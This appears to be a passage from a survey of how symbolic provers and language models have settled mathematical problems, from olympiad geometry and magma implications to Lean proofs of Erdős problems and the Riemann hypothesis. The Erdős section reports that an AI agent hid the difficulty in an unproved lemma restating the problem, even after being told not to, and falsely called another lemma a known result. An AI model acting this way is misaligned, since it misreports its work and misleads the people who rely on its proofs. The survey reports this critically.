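In geometry, the network has a different job. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine for plane geometry. The engine applies fixed rules to the points in a diagram until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. It also turns relations between angles and lengths into linear equations and derives more facts from them. But it cannot add new points to the diagram, and many olympiad proofs require them.

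To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, we can add the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal. When AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine can't finish a proof, the language model proposes a point like D and the engine tries again.

The model's training examples come from the engine. A program draws random diagrams, the engine derives facts about them, and the program works backward from each fact to the points its proof needs. If the proof uses a point that the fact's statement doesn't need, that point becomes an example of a useful construction. About 9 million of the 100 million theorems generated this way provided such an example.

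Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

| Source of extra points | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

Without its model, AlphaGeometry solved 11 fewer problems, or seven fewer when hand-written rules replaced the model. The engine with hand-written rules had ample compute, with 250 parallel workers running for an hour and a half. The difference was much smaller on 231 mostly easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%.

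The successor system depends on its models even more. In Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the new engine alone solved 16 of 50 problems and the full system solved 42. On the 26 problems that needed extra points, the models solved only two with just their most probable answer and nine with 32 varied proposals. The rest required a search over sequences of constructions, with the engine testing each one.

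General-purpose models have been weak at proposing constructions. In 2024, GPT-4 helped the engine solve one more problem. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports only modest gains from prompting GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for constructions, mostly on problems that need at most one extra point. These models are all fairly old or small, so the best models of late 2026 might do much better.

### Wu's method and a solver with hand-written constructions

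A network's value also depends on what it replaces, and the symbolic alternatives turned out to be stronger than the first comparison suggested. Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, gives the points coordinates and turns the problem into polynomial equations. For example, let A = (−1, 0) and B = (1, 0), and let C = (x, y) lie on the circle with diameter AB. The hypothesis is x² + y² − 1 = 0. The angle at C is a right angle if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which expands to the same equation, so the theorem is true. Harder problems have many equations, so the method eliminates variables by polynomial division, then tests whether the conclusion leaves a remainder of zero. It needs no extra points, but its proofs are hard for people to read.

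Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours for each. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method solved 15 with different software, even though four of the problems could not be translated. Fourteen took less than five seconds on a laptop and one took three minutes. On the other translated problems, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

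Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine. Together they solved 21 problems, which reduces AlphaGeometry's lead over purely symbolic methods from seven problems to four. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, bringing the combined total for Wu's method and AlphaGeometry to 27.

The lead disappeared in December 2025, when Duan, Liang and colleagues described HAGeo, a solver with no neural network, in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. HAGeo draws an accurate diagram and looks for numerical coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. For instance, in a triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides, so HAGeo would add that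 midpoint to its list of candidates. In each attempt, it adds randomly chosen candidates to the diagram over six rounds and then runs the symbolic engine.

With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30. Completely random points solved 25, and the engine alone solved 15. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found an error in one of its 25 published proofs.

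They also built a harder test of 409 problems:

| System | Attempts per problem | Solved, of 409 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | similar to 2,048 | 177 |
| Random points | 2,048 | 204 |
| HAGeo | 2,048 | 263 |
| HAGeo | 8,192 | 287 |

HAGeo's better result doesn't prove that hand-written rules choose better points than a network. Its engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, which the older engine can't. AlphaGeometry also ran with a much narrower search than in its original test so that it would fit on the same computer. Random points with the new engine beat the trained model with the old one, which suggests that the engine accounts for much of the difference. The fair comparison is between HAGeo's rules and random points, since both used the same engine, and the rules solved 59 more problems.

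The obvious missing experiment is to give HAGeo's engine a trained language model. AlphaGeometry2 comes closest, since it also has a much faster engine. It solved all 30 of the original problems, but Duan and colleagues didn't run it on their 409 problems. Even with 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 problems rated at least 5 out of 7 for difficulty.

By then, researchers had also tested language models without a symbolic engine. In Chervonyi and colleagues' tests from early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 geometry problems. A few months later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with ordinary written proofs, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts. They solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem. HAGeo also solved the geometry problem, in under 20 seconds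 on ordinary processors. So olympiad geometry no longer requires a symbolic engine, but using one probably still takes much less computation.

### Learned choices in computer algebra

Many computer algebra algorithms leave open choices that don't affect the correctness of the result but can greatly change the amount of work. One example is the order of variables in cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into cells. Even for the short polynomials x³y + 4x² + xy and −x² + 2xy − 1, one order gives 13 cells and the other gives 89. Three variables have six possible orders and five have 120, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

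The early models learned from data in which one variable order was usually best. According to Shafiq and colleagues, two groups corrected this imbalance in 2023 by swapping the names of the variables, which creates new examples with no extra work. Models trained on the original data did poorly on the balanced data, but models trained on the balanced data did well, so there was a pattern to learn beyond the imbalance.

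Researchers may then be able to discard the model. In 2024, Pickering and colleagues measured which properties of the polynomials most influenced the models' choices and built a rule from the top three. The rule is about as simple as the usual hand-written one and runs without machine learning. Another group later found that it performed strongly on a separate set of problems.

At every step, Buchberger's algorithm, the classic method for computing Gröbner bases, chooses two polynomials from its current set and combines them so that their leading terms cancel. Starting from x² − y and xy − 1, it multiplies the first by y and the second by x, then subtracts to get x − y². This polynomial joins the set and forms new pairs with both of the others. Combining it with xy − 1 gives y³ − 1, which is useful because it contains only y. Combining it with x² − y gives xy² − y, which adds nothing because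 it is y times xy − 1. The algorithm must eventually process or rule out every pair, but a good order can avoid a lot of unnecessary work.

In 2020, Peifer and colleagues trained a network to choose these pairs by rewarding it for using fewer polynomial additions. The network learned preferences that were not part of earlier strategies, such as for pairs whose combination has a low degree. These preferences worked better than the earlier strategies even when used as simple rules without the network. But the researchers trained and tested only on random systems in which every polynomial has two terms, so the result may not hold for systems that arise in applications.

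Maple's integration command offers a more practical case. Its 13 methods often give answers that are equivalent but differ greatly in length. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, trained a network to rank the methods by how short their answers would be. For r²cos²x + r²sin²x, which equals r², Maple's fixed order gives

r²(½ cos x sin x + ½x) + r²(−½ cos x sin x + ½x).

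The network's choice gives r²x. On 70,000 new problems from the same generators as the training data, the network picked the best method almost 90% of the time. This fell to 73% on 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite. On 80% of those problems, the network's choice gave an answer within 10% of the shortest possible length, 17.3 percentage points more than with Maple's fixed order. The drop in accuracy resembles Vampire's transfer failure, but Maple still did better with the network than without it.

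A network can also predict whether a method will work. Maple has quick hand-written checks for four of its methods, but some are poor. When the check for one specialized method recommended trying it, the method succeeded only 2% of the time. Barket, England and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, raised this to 63% with a network. The network took about 0.09 seconds per problem, while the hand-written checks took around a millionth of a second. Barket and colleagues expected the network to save time overall because failed methods waste so much of it, but they had not yet measured this.

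### Why a bad choice doesn't give a wrong answer

In all these systems, the symbolic program's own rules produce the result, so a bad choice by the network can waste time but can't make the answer wrong. A network that writes integrals directly with 99% accuracy gets about ten in every 1,000 wrong, and the user has to check all 1,000 to find them. If the network instead chooses integration methods with the same accuracy, about ten integrals take longer or have untidier answers.

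Guidance can still make a program miss an answer. If a network wrongly rules out the only method that works, Maple finds no integral. Maple could avoid this by trying the rejected methods last. The guided version of Vampire no longer selects the oldest clause at regular intervals, so a clause with a low score might never be selected. The prover may therefore lose completeness, though this hardly matters with a 12-second limit.

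The guarantee also depends on the symbolic program having no errors. One step of AlphaGeometry's faulty proof, for the first problem of the 2020 IMO, relied on three points lying on a line, which had not been proved. The language model only proposes points, so the mistake was in the symbolic part, and AlphaGeometry had no separate proof checker to catch it. Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medalist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

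## Mathematical questions settled by symbolic search

Between September 2024 and April 2025, more than fifty people collaborating online answered about 22 million questions in algebra. They found most of the answers with automated provers and exhaustive searches through small tables. Terence Tao launched the project as a trial of new ways to do mathematics in large groups, and its participants describe the outcome in *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025). The project is an unusually informative example of symbolic search because the participants fixed the list of questions in advance and accounted for every one.

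### How the project proved and refuted implications

The questions concern magmas, the sets with a single operation ◇ from the contest problems above. The project's 4,694 laws are all those that use ◇ at most four times, counting laws as the same if they differ only in variable names or the order of the two sides. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws.

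Some implications take one line to prove. Under the law x ◇ y = z ◇ w, all products are equal. Setting z = y and w = x gives x ◇ y = y ◇ x, so this law implies commutativity.

To refute an implication, we need an operation that satisfies one law and violates the other. For example, commutativity does not imply associativity, the law (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). Two elements are enough to show this:

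| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1.

A single table that satisfies 1,000 of the laws and violates the other 3,694 refutes 3,694,000 implications. Bolan and colleagues searched all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, about 98% of all the false ones.

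There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, far too many to search in this way. For larger sets, the participants looked mainly at operations with a simple formula, such as x ◇ y = ax + by with arithmetic modulo a prime number. One of their examples is the law

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y),

which does not imply x = x ◇ x. Take x ◇ y = x + 7y modulo 11. Working outward from the innermost bracket gives x + 7y, then 8x + 7y, then 8x + 14y, which is 8x + 3y modulo 11. The last step gives y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y, which equals x modulo 11, so the law holds. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so x = x ◇ x fails. There are 11¹²¹ tables with eleven elements but only 121 choices of a and b, so a program can try them all instantly.

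More than eight million true implications followed from just 10,657 direct proofs and two rules. The first rule is that if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The second is that reversing the order of every product in two laws preserves any implication between them. Automated provers handled nearly all of the proving. With its default settings, Prover9, which the CASC organizers keep unchanged as a baseline, can prove all the consequences of a law in at most a second, except for two laws and their mirror images. At that speed, one computer could cover almost the whole list in under an hour and a half.

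To avoid relying on the provers being free of bugs, the participants wrote scripts that turned each prover's output into a Lean proof. Lean checked the 10,657 proofs along with 586,925 refutations. Separate programs then worked out the rest of the 22 million answers from these, because checking them all in Lean would have taken too long.

### The cases that Vampire could not settle

*Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* reports how far a single prover gets without any help from people. The experiment gave Vampire every pair separately, so it could not use one answer to derive another. It alternated between Vampire's usual saturation search and its finite model builder, which uses a SAT solver to look for a table. Each run covered only the pairs that the earlier runs had left open:

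| Method | Limit per pair | Refuted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite models | 500 million instructions | 13,837,151 | 275,209 |
| Saturation | 500 million instructions | 778 | 7,895,986 |
| Finite models | 60 seconds | 16,302 | 0 |
| Saturation | 600 seconds | 36 | 2,390 |
| Finite models | 600 seconds | 28 | 0 |
| Total | | 13,854,295 | 8,173,585 |

The totals add up to 22,027,880, which is 1,062 short of the number of questions. Bolan and colleagues count 8,178,279 true implications, but their figure includes the 4,694 in which a law implies itself. Without those, it equals Vampire's total. Vampire therefore proved every true implication, and the 1,062 remaining implications are all false.

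Of these, 752 have a finite counterexample that Vampire didn't find in time. The other 310 have only infinite counterexamples, so no search through finite tables could ever refute them. The following two laws show how this can happen:

x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x

Under the upper law, multiplying x by z on the right, by y on the left, by z on the right again and by y on the left again gives back x. In a finite magma, this is possible only if each of these multiplications is reversible. The same alternating sequence must then also give back x when it starts with a left multiplication, and setting y and z equal to x gives the lower law.

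In an infinite magma, the multiplications need not be reversible. On the integers, let x ◇ y be 2x minus half of y, rounding the half down. This operation satisfies the upper law, although left multiplication sends 0 and 1 to the same number. It violates the lower law at x = 1, because 1 ◇ 1 = 2, 2 ◇ 1 = 4, 1 ◇ 4 = 0 and 0 ◇ 1 = 0.

About 820 implications hold for all finite magmas but fail for some infinite one. Vampire must have refuted around 510 of them by running out of new clauses to derive, which shows that a counterexample exists without constructing it. The participants refuted many difficult implications with what they call greedy constructions. They began with a partly filled infinite table that violated one law, then filled in entries one by one under rules that kept the other law true. Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own construction. The hardest took several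 months to find and formalize, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

Provers also helped with these constructions. A counterexample is easier to build if it has some extra property, such as an element that leaves every other element unchanged, but the property must not force the law that the counterexample has to violate. In one case, the participants ran Prover9 for 20 minutes and Vampire for almost 17 to see whether two such properties would force that law. Neither prover found a conflict. This didn't prove that none exists, but it was enough to guide people to an infinite counterexample.

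People also made the finite searches much faster. The law x = (y ◇ y) ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x)) does not imply x = x ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ x)), but the smallest counterexamples have 15 elements. Mace4, a model finder distributed with Prover9, had not finished searching the 11-element tables after seven hours. The participants noticed that in any finite magma satisfying the law, left multiplication by a square never sends two different elements to the same place. With this fact in the input, Mace4 ruled out 11-element counterexamples in under five minutes. Adding another consequence of the law, (x ◇ x) ◇ x = x ◇ x, cut the time to less than a second. These facts let the program abandon bad tables sooner without changing which tables are solutions. But a stronger fact of the same kind slowed the search down, so the effect is hard to predict.

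Programs are starting to do some of the work on infinite counterexamples. The contest solvers by Kissas and by Ma and colleagues check whether any of a few fixed infinite operations fits the problem. Kissas reports only limited success. The program in Zhao's *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) instead constructs an infinite operation, together with a proof that it satisfies the given law. The results include 28 new classifications of laws that use the operation five times.

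Nobody could determine whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x in every finite magma. The implication fails for infinite magmas, and Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that it fails for finite ones as well. They also obtained false proofs of the implication by misplacing "for all" in the input to a prover, which then validly proved a different statement from the one they meant.

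### What language models contributed

Bolan and colleagues report that language models helped mainly with code for the project's websites and with autocompletion in Lean, although some participants had hoped the models would write many of the proofs. In the one mathematical contribution they describe, ChatGPT guessed a complete set of simplification rules for the law x ◇ y = x ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ z). Such rules reduce two expressions to the same form exactly when the law makes them equal. The participants verified the guess, and the rules settled every implication from that law. On most of the difficult cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people had not already thought of.

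The participants trained a much smaller neural network, with five layers, to read two laws and predict whether one implies the other. It was right on 99.7% of the pairs it had not seen. When trained on only 0.1% of all pairs, or about 22,000, it was still right 92.2% of the time. Always answering "no" would be right about 63% of the time, so the network had learned something about the laws. But 99.7% accuracy still means around 66,000 errors over the full list, with no indication of where they are. Vampire left 1,062 pairs open, and its answers for the rest all agree with the project's totals. Bolan and colleagues suggest using such a network on larger laws to decide whether a prover should first look for a proof or a counterexample.

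In January 2026, Shreyas Srinivas, one of the participants, wrote in Siddhartha Gadgil's online thread *Discussion* (2026) that modern AI had been "next to useless" in the project, while classical provers excelled. Gadgil agreed that symbolic methods are much better in many cases, and that hybrid systems are best in many others.

Tao had been milder a month earlier, in a blog post that Jose Brox quotes in *Employing the newest AI tools* (2025). Tao pointed out that the participants had done most of the work in 2024, before the most advanced models came out. He also wrote that AI tools could settle many of the implications, but that automated provers already handled the overwhelming majority of the same ones with far fewer resources. This account is compatible with Srinivas's, because even a capable tool can add almost nothing to a project if a tool that needs fewer resources has already solved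 everything it can solve.

Brox asked in the same thread whether newer AI systems could redo the project without seeing its data. Srinivas replied that redoing all of it would be "a painful task", and apparently nobody has published such an attempt. Several people had tried and failed to settle the open finite question with Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. One of them, Alex Meiburg, expected the counterexample to be small enough to write on a sheet of paper. He noted that a proof-writing system has little to do until someone finds it.

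The SAIR Foundation contest described earlier is the closest thing to a rerun. In its first stage, entrants had to condense the project's results into a short, human-readable "cheat sheet" (Tao, 2026, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*). The second stage required Lean proofs, and Kissas's symbolic program missed only one problem. The language model on that leaderboard was gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model from 2025. The organizers have not published how often the entrants' programs called it. Ma and colleagues' program also solved 800 problems from the first stage's evaluation without calling a model.

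The contest shows that symbolic programs are enough for these problems, but it doesn't test the best language models of 2026, which have proved far deeper theorems. It would be surprising if those models still failed on most of these implications. The stronger argument for provers is that they can settle nearly all 22 million questions on ordinary processors, in seconds or less each.

### The Robbins problem

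Symbolic search had solved well-known open problems long before this project. In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that "or" is commutative and associative. The third is

not(not(a or b) or not(a or not-b)) = a.

Every Boolean algebra satisfies the three Robbins axioms, which are commutativity, associativity and the Robbins equation. Whether every algebra that satisfies them is Boolean remained an open question for about sixty years. In October 1996, after a search of about eight days, William McCune's prover EQP proved that the three equations imply all the other laws of Boolean algebra.

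Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to derive one of several simpler conditions, such as the existence of two elements c and d for which "c or d" equals c. EQP found the missing derivation. The proof is short enough for people to check by hand, but its intermediate expressions are long and have no obvious meaning, so a person would have little reason to try them.

Bolan and colleagues mention a similar case from the same period as the Robbins problem. If a magma satisfies the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), all its elements are equal, but every known proof of this came from a computer. Participants in their project later reworked one of these proofs into a form that people can follow.

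### A 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether we can color every positive whole number red or blue so that every triple contains both colors. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek turned this question into a problem for SAT solvers and proved that no such coloring exists, as described in the proceedings of a National Academies workshop on AI and mathematics.

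The problem concerns infinitely many numbers, but a contradiction among finitely many of them is enough. Give each number a variable that is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then produces two clauses:

- x3 or x4 or x5
- not-x3 or not-x4 or not-x5

In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, each positive integer must be colored red or blue so that every triple satisfying a² + b² = c² contains both colors. Heule and colleagues found that the numbers up to 7,824 can be colored this way but those up to 7,825 cannot. The coloring is easy to check, but the impossibility proof has to cover 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings. They first used one kind of solver to split the problem into about a million parts, choosing the splits to make each part much easier. Clause-learning solvers then solved the parts. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

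The complete proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. The researchers checked it with a separate program and published a compressed 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. There could still have been a mistake in translating the problem into clauses. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later ruled this out by using the proof assistant Coq to verify both the translation and a program for checking the solver's proof.

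### Features that make a problem suitable

All these problems have short, exact statements. They are either finite or purely equational, so a program can start with almost no background knowledge. Translating them is comparatively easy, although the false proofs in the equational project show that people still make mistakes.

These questions also involve many cases or derivation steps that a program can generate and test quickly. A person could check any one of the two-element tables, but not billions of larger ones. The program can discard a failed case without anyone understanding why it failed. The resulting proof for the Pythagorean triples establishes the result but gives little idea why the limit is 7,825.

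Most importantly, the solutions required few new concepts. The provers could write each step in the language of the original problem, whereas the short proof of the pigeonhole principle needs counting. The equational project needed some new ideas, mainly for infinite counterexamples, and people supplied most of them. People also supplied Winker's conditions and translated the Pythagorean triples problem into clauses, so none of these results came from search alone.

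### Failures that go unreported

Successful cases show that symbolic search can settle open questions, but not how often it does. EQP's eight-day run is famous because it worked. People have surely run provers for weeks on other open problems and found nothing, but they rarely publish those failures. Without a count of them, we can't calculate a success rate. The same problem applies to language models.

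The Equational Theories Project largely avoids this bias by reporting on every question on its list. But its organizers chose the subject partly because it suited automated tools, and most of the questions were easy. Vampire's success rate of more than 99.99% therefore can't be carried over to other areas of algebra, let alone the rest of mathematics.

Reports of success can also hide how much work went into the program and make a problem look easy. For one contest problem, Ma and colleagues' solver found no proof in 810 seconds because a bug kept useless equations of the form s = s in the search. Once they fixed the bug, the solver found the proof in 0.6 seconds.

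A side project by Bolan and colleagues shows more clearly where provers begin to fail. They searched 298,012,537 laws with up to eight uses of the operation for single laws that define division in a group. Simple tests and counterexamples eliminated all but 213. Prover9 proved that 179 of these work, although some of the proofs took 20 times as long as checking all eight million true implications in the main project. One proof took several hours at first, but only 0.2 seconds with better settings. Another 21 laws work for finite magmas, but the participants could not settle them for infinite ones. For the last 13, the searches found neither a proof nor a counterexample, even with up to ten hours for each attempt.

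## Mathematical questions settled by language models with a proof checker

Language models that write proofs in Lean have now settled questions that need many new concepts, whereas the problems settled by symbolic search needed few. By May 2026 the models were solving open problems for a few hundred dollars each, and in November they proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Planning, checking and retrying

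Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, shows how the method works. It reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with formally checked solutions to five of the six problems. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes this loop:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. The model reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
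3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean returns error messages for any statement that makes no formal sense, and the model corrects them.
5. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
6. If the theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas, revises or adds others, and repeats the process.

Lean makes this easier by accepting the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. It checks everything around the gap and records the gap. A model can therefore use an unproved lemma to prove the theorem first, then prove the lemma later. The finished proof must not contain any "sorry".

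Many of the lemmas are wrong at first. For example, a model might write that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 rather than 2, and the lemma is false. Aristotle's search can try to prove the negation of any goal, so it can discover errors like this. A corrected lemma would require b to be at most a.

The search in step 5 also uses a language model, which reads the current goal and proposes a short piece of Lean code. The code either proves the goal or replaces it with new ones. For example, it might split the goal "P and Q" into P and Q. Aristotle tries the more promising pieces of code first, but when one creates several goals, it works on the hardest goal first, because proving the others is wasted effort if that one turns out to be unprovable. On difficult problems, Harmonic also retrains the model on its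 own attempts at the problem before it tries again.

More recent systems can handle much longer arguments. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two research papers in about 27,000 lines of Lean, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. These theorems already had prose proofs, so the task was to translate them into Lean. Anthropic did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem. According to SiliconANGLE, its model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and mathematicians had expected the job to take several years.

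### A trial on 353 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind measured how often the method succeeds by running its system, AlphaProof Nexus, on every problem in a fixed collection. Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than 1,200 open problems, and the collection was the 353 that had Lean statements at the time. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues report that the system solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years.

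Problem 125 illustrates the level of difficulty. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same in base 4. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a from A and b from B, make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. There are more than enough pairs for this, so counting alone doesn't rule it out. But the sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, the largest element of A below 3⁵ = 243 is 121, and the largest element of B below 4⁴ = 256 is 85. These add up to 206, and any sum that uses a larger element is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The agent's proof combines gaps like this at many scales to show that the answer is no.

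A successful proof cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the 344 failures. If each failure had cost only as much as a success, the total cost per solved problem would be about 39 times higher.

People chose the collection, and experts on the team checked that each solved Lean statement matched the original question. Aarhus University describes a similar role for its mathematician Gergely Bérczi, who picked suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write the proofs in prose. The checks mattered for problems 125 and 741, whose original texts just said "density". The agent first solved versions based on an unintended meaning of the word, then solved the corrected versions.

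In failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A reader could easily miss either gap in a prose proof, but Lean rejects both because the lemma is still marked "sorry".

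### The simple agent and the full one

Besides its basic loop, AlphaProof Nexus keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, which other models rank by how promising they look. It can also pass a lemma to AlphaProof, an earlier system that searches through individual proof steps. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested how much these additions helped by running simpler agents on the nine solved problems.

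The basic agent, which only wrote Lean, read the error messages and tried again, solved all nine problems without a shared collection or AlphaProof. The full system cost a fifth to a half as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on four others. Neither AlphaProof's step-by-step search alone nor the basic agent with smaller language models solved any of the nine.

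The comparison slightly favors the full system because it had already solved these nine problems. The basic agent might have solved others among the 344, but nobody ran it on them. Problem 125 is still difficult for simpler agents. *h1* (2026) tested a newer prover on six of the nine problems, and every attempt at 125 reached Lean's time limit.

A second set of problems supports the case for simple agents. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists conjectures alongside its sequences, and Tsoukalas and colleagues had a model translate 492 of them into Lean. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the conjectures.

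*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that three months later, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%) of the same 492 conjectures with a simple loop and a limit of $50 per conjecture. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average cost of a solution was $6 to $10, roughly the same as for AlphaProof Nexus. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference, and neither did using a more elaborate agent. The models were newer than the one inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the improvement from 44 to 147 doesn't prove that the simple design is better, but it does suggest that a better model helps more than a more complicated system around it.

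Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia lists no literature on the sequence. Some of the formal statements may also be wrong. Adamczewski rechecked Claude's proofs with a second tool, which rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formalizations had an unusual defect. It also accepted two that the first tool could not finish checking, for a total of 144.

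### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which this sum has no finite value. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every other zero has real part 1/2. If true, it would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two very different techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from an OpenAI result on October 6 to the finished proof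 on November 16, less than six weeks.

One of Claude's suggestions shows the kind of step involved. A version of the Riemann hypothesis for polynomials has been a theorem for decades, and Sergei Stepanov's proof relies on polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity. We can detect such zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof replaces multiplicity with long chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts.

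These chains lead to the proof's hardest lemma. As *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) explains, the lemma bounds certain sums over primes from above throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part above 1/2 would make the sums exceed this bound. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, any zero with real part below 1/2 would have a partner with real part above 1/2, so the bound rules those out too.

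Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof directly in Lean. It has 17 million lines, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker verified it in 28 minutes and another in just over three, each on a large multi-core computer. A version with only about 76,000 lines appeared on November 25, and Rubinstein confirmed it too.

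### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to the blocks of a large matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024, further work had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected that it could fall to 2.

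OpenAI's AI proved that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, this means that multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications instead of a trillion. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains both halves of the result, namely a method that achieves this exponent and a proof that no method can have a lower one. The method came first, in early October. People quickly understood it well enough to prove it in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for specialists.

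The second half, released on November 24, shows that no method can do better. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses that method to compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Compressing the network repeatedly would make it smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. The argument is 111 pages long and introduces several new concepts, including a "price" for multidimensional arrays that behaves like a distance.

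Lean has checked the exponent, but not everything in the manuscript. The formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the manuscript also allows division and gives a minimum number of operations for every n. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite fields. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which two checkers accepted and which uses no library except Mathlib.

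### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

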